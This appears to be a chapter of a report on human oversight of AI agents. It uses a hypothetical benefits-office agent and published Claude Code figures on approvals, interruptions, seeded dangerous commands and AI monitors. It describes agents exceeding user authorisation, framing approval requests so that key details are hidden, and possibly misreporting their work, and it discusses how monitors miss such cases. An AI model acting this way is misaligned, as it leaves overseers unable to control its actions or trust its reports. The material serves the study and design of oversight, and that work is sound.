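Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects to relying on human reviewers without evidence that they can do the job. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring it can do harm, because governments can justify a flawed system by saying that a person will catch its errors, and blame that person when errors get through. Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public or its representatives would then review this justification before the agency could adopt the system.

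Others share Green's doubts. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says there is no evidence that it works. That goes too far, since child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania rejected many of the labels their software mistakenly displayed. But they followed more than half, which supports Green's view that a law shouldn't assume reviewers will catch errors.

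The AI Act doesn't depend on reviewers alone, which answers part of Green's criticism. Providers must also manage risks, check the quality of their data and meet accuracy requirements, and Article 14 presents oversight partly as protection against the risks that remain. However, the Act doesn't expressly require deployers to show that their reviewers catch errors, so an agency could still use the presence of reviewers to reassure the public without testing how well they do this.

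A system can also be worth using even if oversight is weak. The benefits office's caseworkers miss most of the software's errors, but without the software they would make more than twice as many wrong decisions. Under Green's proposal, the office could still make this argument, but it would have to justify the software by its accuracy and the harm its remaining errors do, not by a promise that caseworkers will catch them.

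His proposal puts most of the scrutiny before adoption, when an agency can still decide against the system. But evidence from a trial can go out of date. The share of errors caught at the benefits office halved between March and September after managers shortened the reviews, and an approval process completed before launch could not have detected that drop.

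## What changes when the AI is an agent asking for approval?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and asks permission for some of them. The person overseeing it answers a series of requests, whereas a caseworker reviewing recommendations makes one decision per claim. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent can make dozens of tool calls (individual uses of a tool) on one task, and some take effect before anyone has looked at them.

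### One task and its log entries

Suppose the benefits office now has an agent that can read claims, change records, prepare payments and send letters. The part-time worker has won his appeal, and a caseworker, R08, types "Carry out the appeal decision on claim 04417". The agent proposes a plan, which she approves. It reads the payslip without asking, because the manager has given it standing permission to read claim documents.

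The agent then asks to correct the man's earnings to €900, and R08 approves. But the tool call behind the request changes his earnings for every month since January, although he only claimed in March, so the software works out arrears from January. R08 notices that the total is too high, stops the agent before it pays, and restores the old figures for January and February.

The log needs to link these entries:

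| Entry | Example | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Carry out the appeal decision on claim 04417", from R08 | Did anyone ask for this? |
| Plan | Correct earnings, recalculate, pay arrears, write to claimant | Did later steps depart from it? |
| Standing permission | Agent may read claim documents; the manager set this on 1 April | Why did nobody approve the reading of the payslip? |
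| Tool call | Set monthly earnings to €900 from 1 January | What did the agent try to do? |
| Request as displayed | "Correct earnings to €900 to match payslip?" | What did R08 think she was approving? |
| Approval or refusal | R08 approved after 3 seconds | Who allowed it, and how quickly? |
| Result | Earnings changed for January to April | What did the tool call change? |
| Interruption | R08 stopped the agent before the payment | How far had it got? |
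| Reversal | R08 restored January and February | Is anything still wrong? |

The approval should point to the exact tool call, for instance by storing its hash, because a task may contain several similar requests that share a task number. The log should also link a refusal to whatever the agent did next. If R08 had refused, the agent might have tried another way of correcting the earnings.

The log also has to show how each action got permission. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users can switch between permission modes during a session. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, while in auto mode a second AI model reviews actions. If no person approved an action, it could therefore have gone ahead under a standing permission, on the second model's decision,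 or because of a fault.

As with recommendations, the log may need more than two values for the person's answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that lets people either confirm a proposed action or take it back and change the details. If R08 had changed "from 1 January" to "from 1 March" and then approved the action, a log with only "approved" and "refused" would not have recorded her correction.

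### How often people approve, and how often they interrupt

Most published figures on approvals come from Claude Code, so they describe programmers more than caseworkers:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approve | 97% |
| Plans that users reject | 39% |
| Full automatic approval, users with fewer than 50 sessions | about 20% |
| Full automatic approval, users with 750 sessions | over 40% |
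| Turns interrupted, users with around 10 sessions | 5% |
| Turns interrupted, more experienced users | about 9% |

The first two figures are from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the rest are from the company's February study. Full automatic approval means the agent runs without asking about individual actions. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

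Most of these requests are probably harmless. The 97% figure covers only the requests that people still see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for system commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Standing permissions can make a reviewer look more careful than she is. If R08 refuses 30 of 1,000 requests, her refusal rate is 3%. Suppose the manager then gives standing permission for the kinds of request she never refused, which make up 900 of the 1,000. She still refuses 30, but now reviews only 100, so her refusal rate rises to 30% without any change in her behavior.

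An agent's override rate can be measured per request or per task, and the two rates differ. If each task involves 20 requests and a reviewer has a 3% chance of refusing any one of them, she would refuse at least one request in about 46% of tasks (1 − 0.97²⁰). An office comparing an agent with its old recommendation software would have to decide which rate to use.

### Why automatic approval and interruptions can rise together

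A user who approves each action can object by refusing a request. Once she turns on automatic approval, she has to interrupt the agent instead. Suppose she objects in nine turns out of 100. With manual approval, six of these objections might be refusals and three interruptions, which gives an interruption rate of 3%. With automatic approval, all nine are interruptions and the rate is 9%, although she objects just as often.

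Anthropic interprets its figures this way, and suggests that experienced users may also have a better sense of when to step in. The company is probably right that many of them are still paying attention. But the figures compare users at different stages, and anyone who reached 750 sessions did so within about five months of signing up, at roughly five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have worked differently from the start. They may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

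An interruption isn't always oversight either. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users just wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they supply context or corrections on about 3% of turns.

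Inside Anthropic, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have had less to correct.

The log should also record the agent's questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If an agent stops to ask whether the arrears should start in January or March, the caseworker may prevent an error by answering, without refusing or interrupting anything.

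### Catching one dangerous request among many

To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, in effect a seeded case. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The second AI model used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

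| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| AI check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and missed 110, so the testers added very little to the AI check.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention because they have already approved so many requests. But testers who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers all along, which could explain some of the drop.

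The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk, but they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results to justify making auto mode the default. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in a stream of requests, but it would be a poor estimate for a caseworker who approves ten payments a day.

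The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that automatic checking is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous actions would still have gone ahead. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions.

### Does overseeing an agent wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent's user has to do her own work while also judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe, correct and part of a sensible plan. The agent produces information faster than she can review it, so she falls back on quick judgements. As it takes over more of the work, she gets less practice at the tasks she needs to understand to correct it.

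In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the last step as an irony of automation: the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could feed back into the AI, because developers often train and evaluate systems on users' reactions. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed plans, training on those approvals could make agents produce more such plans.

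Experienced programmers overseeing agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other programmers describe approving requests as stultifying. Studies of AI use in other fields report weaker critical thinking and loss of skill, and one found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

The evidence for short-term fatigue is fairly strong and includes Anthropic's experiment. The evidence that overseeing agents erodes a person's skills over months or years is much weaker. People writing essays aren't overseeing an agent, and lower connectivity during a task doesn't show a lost ability. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and contains no experiment of its own.

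One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns but have to authorise the actions an agent takes. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The rise in interruptions suggests that people do change how they supervise agents, but nobody has shown whether this helps them catch more errors.

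Another objection is that better explanations and richer logs will solve the problem. The three researchers partly agree, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that no screen design can give her a break. They recommend changing the work as well as the software:

- Agents should present related actions together for review, and people should record their own view before seeing an agent's recommendation.
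- Employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the task without AI, and drop targets that reward volume.
- Organisations should plant known errors, and give people who miss them a break or more training.

The paper also suggests measures that an office could take from an approval log. If an agent's actions become more complex but review time stays the same, the reviewer may no longer be keeping up. An office could also check whether the agent's requests become more confidently worded or easier to skim as its users tire. The paper acknowledges that people can game such measures and that employers can misuse them for surveillance.

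### Fewer approvals, chosen with more care

The alternative to approving every action is monitoring by exception. The agent carries out routine steps on its own, and a person decides only on actions specified in advance, such as making a payment or changing more than one month's earnings. Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In its view, what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

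Frequent approval requests cause delays as well as fatigue. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a person. Suppose the benefits agent makes 12 requests per claim and a caseworker handles 20 claims a day. At 30 seconds each, her 240 requests take two hours. If the agent asks only twice per claim, before paying and before sending a letter, she has 40 requests and can spend three minutes on each in the same two hours. That would give her time to see that the arrears start in January.

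Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which gives some support to this approach. They may reject more plans because they can judge a plan against what they want, but a plan is also more likely to need changing than a single routine command.

Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest limiting what an agent may do alone and reviewing whole batches. But their argument also implies that if the caseworker sees only two requests per claim, she may know too little about the other steps to judge either one. Gaube and colleagues make intervention depend on the person having the power to act and understanding when to do so, and a stop button provides only the power.

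Deciding which actions are routine is difficult because a reversible action can still lead to harm in a later step. The agent's change to the January earnings was reversible, and became dangerous only because a payment would follow from it. The office should therefore judge each step by how its result will be used in later steps. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it examined were irreversible, which suggests that organisations could reserve approval for a small share of actions, but requiring approval only for irreversible actions would have missed the change to the earnings.

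An AI check can review the actions nobody looks at, but it makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it could mistake approval of an earlier, similar action for permission to take the new one.

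R08's instruction to "carry out the appeal decision" could mislead a check in the same way. It authorised a correction for the months in the claim, but not for January. Because the log links the tool call to the instruction, an auditor can see that the agent went beyond it.

Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, and an AI model graded the harm, so the mode may not explain the whole difference. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A benefits office should probably have a person review payments and refusals.

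### When the approver sees only the agent's account

R08 approved a request that the agent had worded as "Correct earnings to €900 to match payslip?" The wording was accurate but left out the months affected. A log that stored only that wording and her answer would show a sensible request and a reasonable approval.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) distinguishes language that informs a supervisor from language that only secures approval. A summary can look like an explanation but only secure approval. Suppose an agent reports that it settled a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The supervisor can't tell from the wording whether this is an honest account or a way to avoid further questions. If the agent adds that the older version still refers to a component the team has removed, someone else can check that claim.

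Lumbroso therefore wants agents to state, for every consequential choice, what would have led them to choose differently. The benefits agent could write, "Change earnings from March, because the claim began in March; if it began earlier, include the earlier months." R08 could compare that with the claim date in seconds. Lumbroso also wants agents to name anything they haven't verified. His examples come mainly from his own projects, so we don't know how well his proposals work elsewhere. An agent could also invent a condition, though a check might expose it.

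A better screen would take its description of the change from the earnings database instead of the agent. The database could list the months about to change, with the old and new figures side by side, and the log could store that list with the request. Anthropic takes a similar precaution with its AI check, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

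The reviewer's reasons may come from the agent too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to evaluate a policy with an AI agent's help. Each of four analytical choices had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

When the researchers asked for reasons, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Since both options were defensible, the analysts didn't necessarily choose badly. But an auditor reading their reasons would have seen little sign of how much the agent had influenced their choices.

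At the benefits office, this makes a caseworker's written reason weaker evidence that she thought independently. If the log contains her conversation with the agent, an auditor could compare her reason with what the agent told her. The auditor could also compare it with any view she recorded before the agent argued for approval.

### When the log is too long to read

Agents can produce more text than their users can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. By August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the resulting failure "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before a visible error gets through.

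An auditor has the same problem. If the benefits agent carries out 1,000 tasks a month with 40 log entries each, reading all 40,000 entries at ten seconds apiece would take about 111 hours. She could reasonably have another AI model summarise them to help her find tasks to examine, but somebody would have to check the summary too.

In Anthropic's February study, researchers used Claude to judge whether people were involved in agents' actions, and estimated that they were in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. When the researchers checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates as upper limits. An office that used an AI model to summarise its log could likewise overestimate how much its caseworkers were doing.

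Ordinary software should handle simple tallies and lists where it can, such as totalling refusals or listing payments without an approval. The AI summary should cite the log entries behind each statement, and the office should keep the original entries along with the summarising model's version and instructions. The auditor can then check a random sample of tasks against their summaries. She should include tasks summarised as uneventful, because checking only the reported problems would miss any that the summary left out.

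Even the full log may contain only what the agent reported. The auditor needs evidence the agent cannot write or edit: the earnings database's change history, the payment system's record of payments, and copies of the letters sent. She also needs a blind re-review of some tasks, because records that match the log would show only that the agent paid what it reported paying.

The office can also test whether the agent reports honestly on its own work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent a task it cannot complete, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it reports the problem. The office could invent a claim with no payslip and ask the agent to confirm the earnings from the payslip. If the agent reports that the payslip shows €900, the office has good reason to stop accepting its summaries as evidence.
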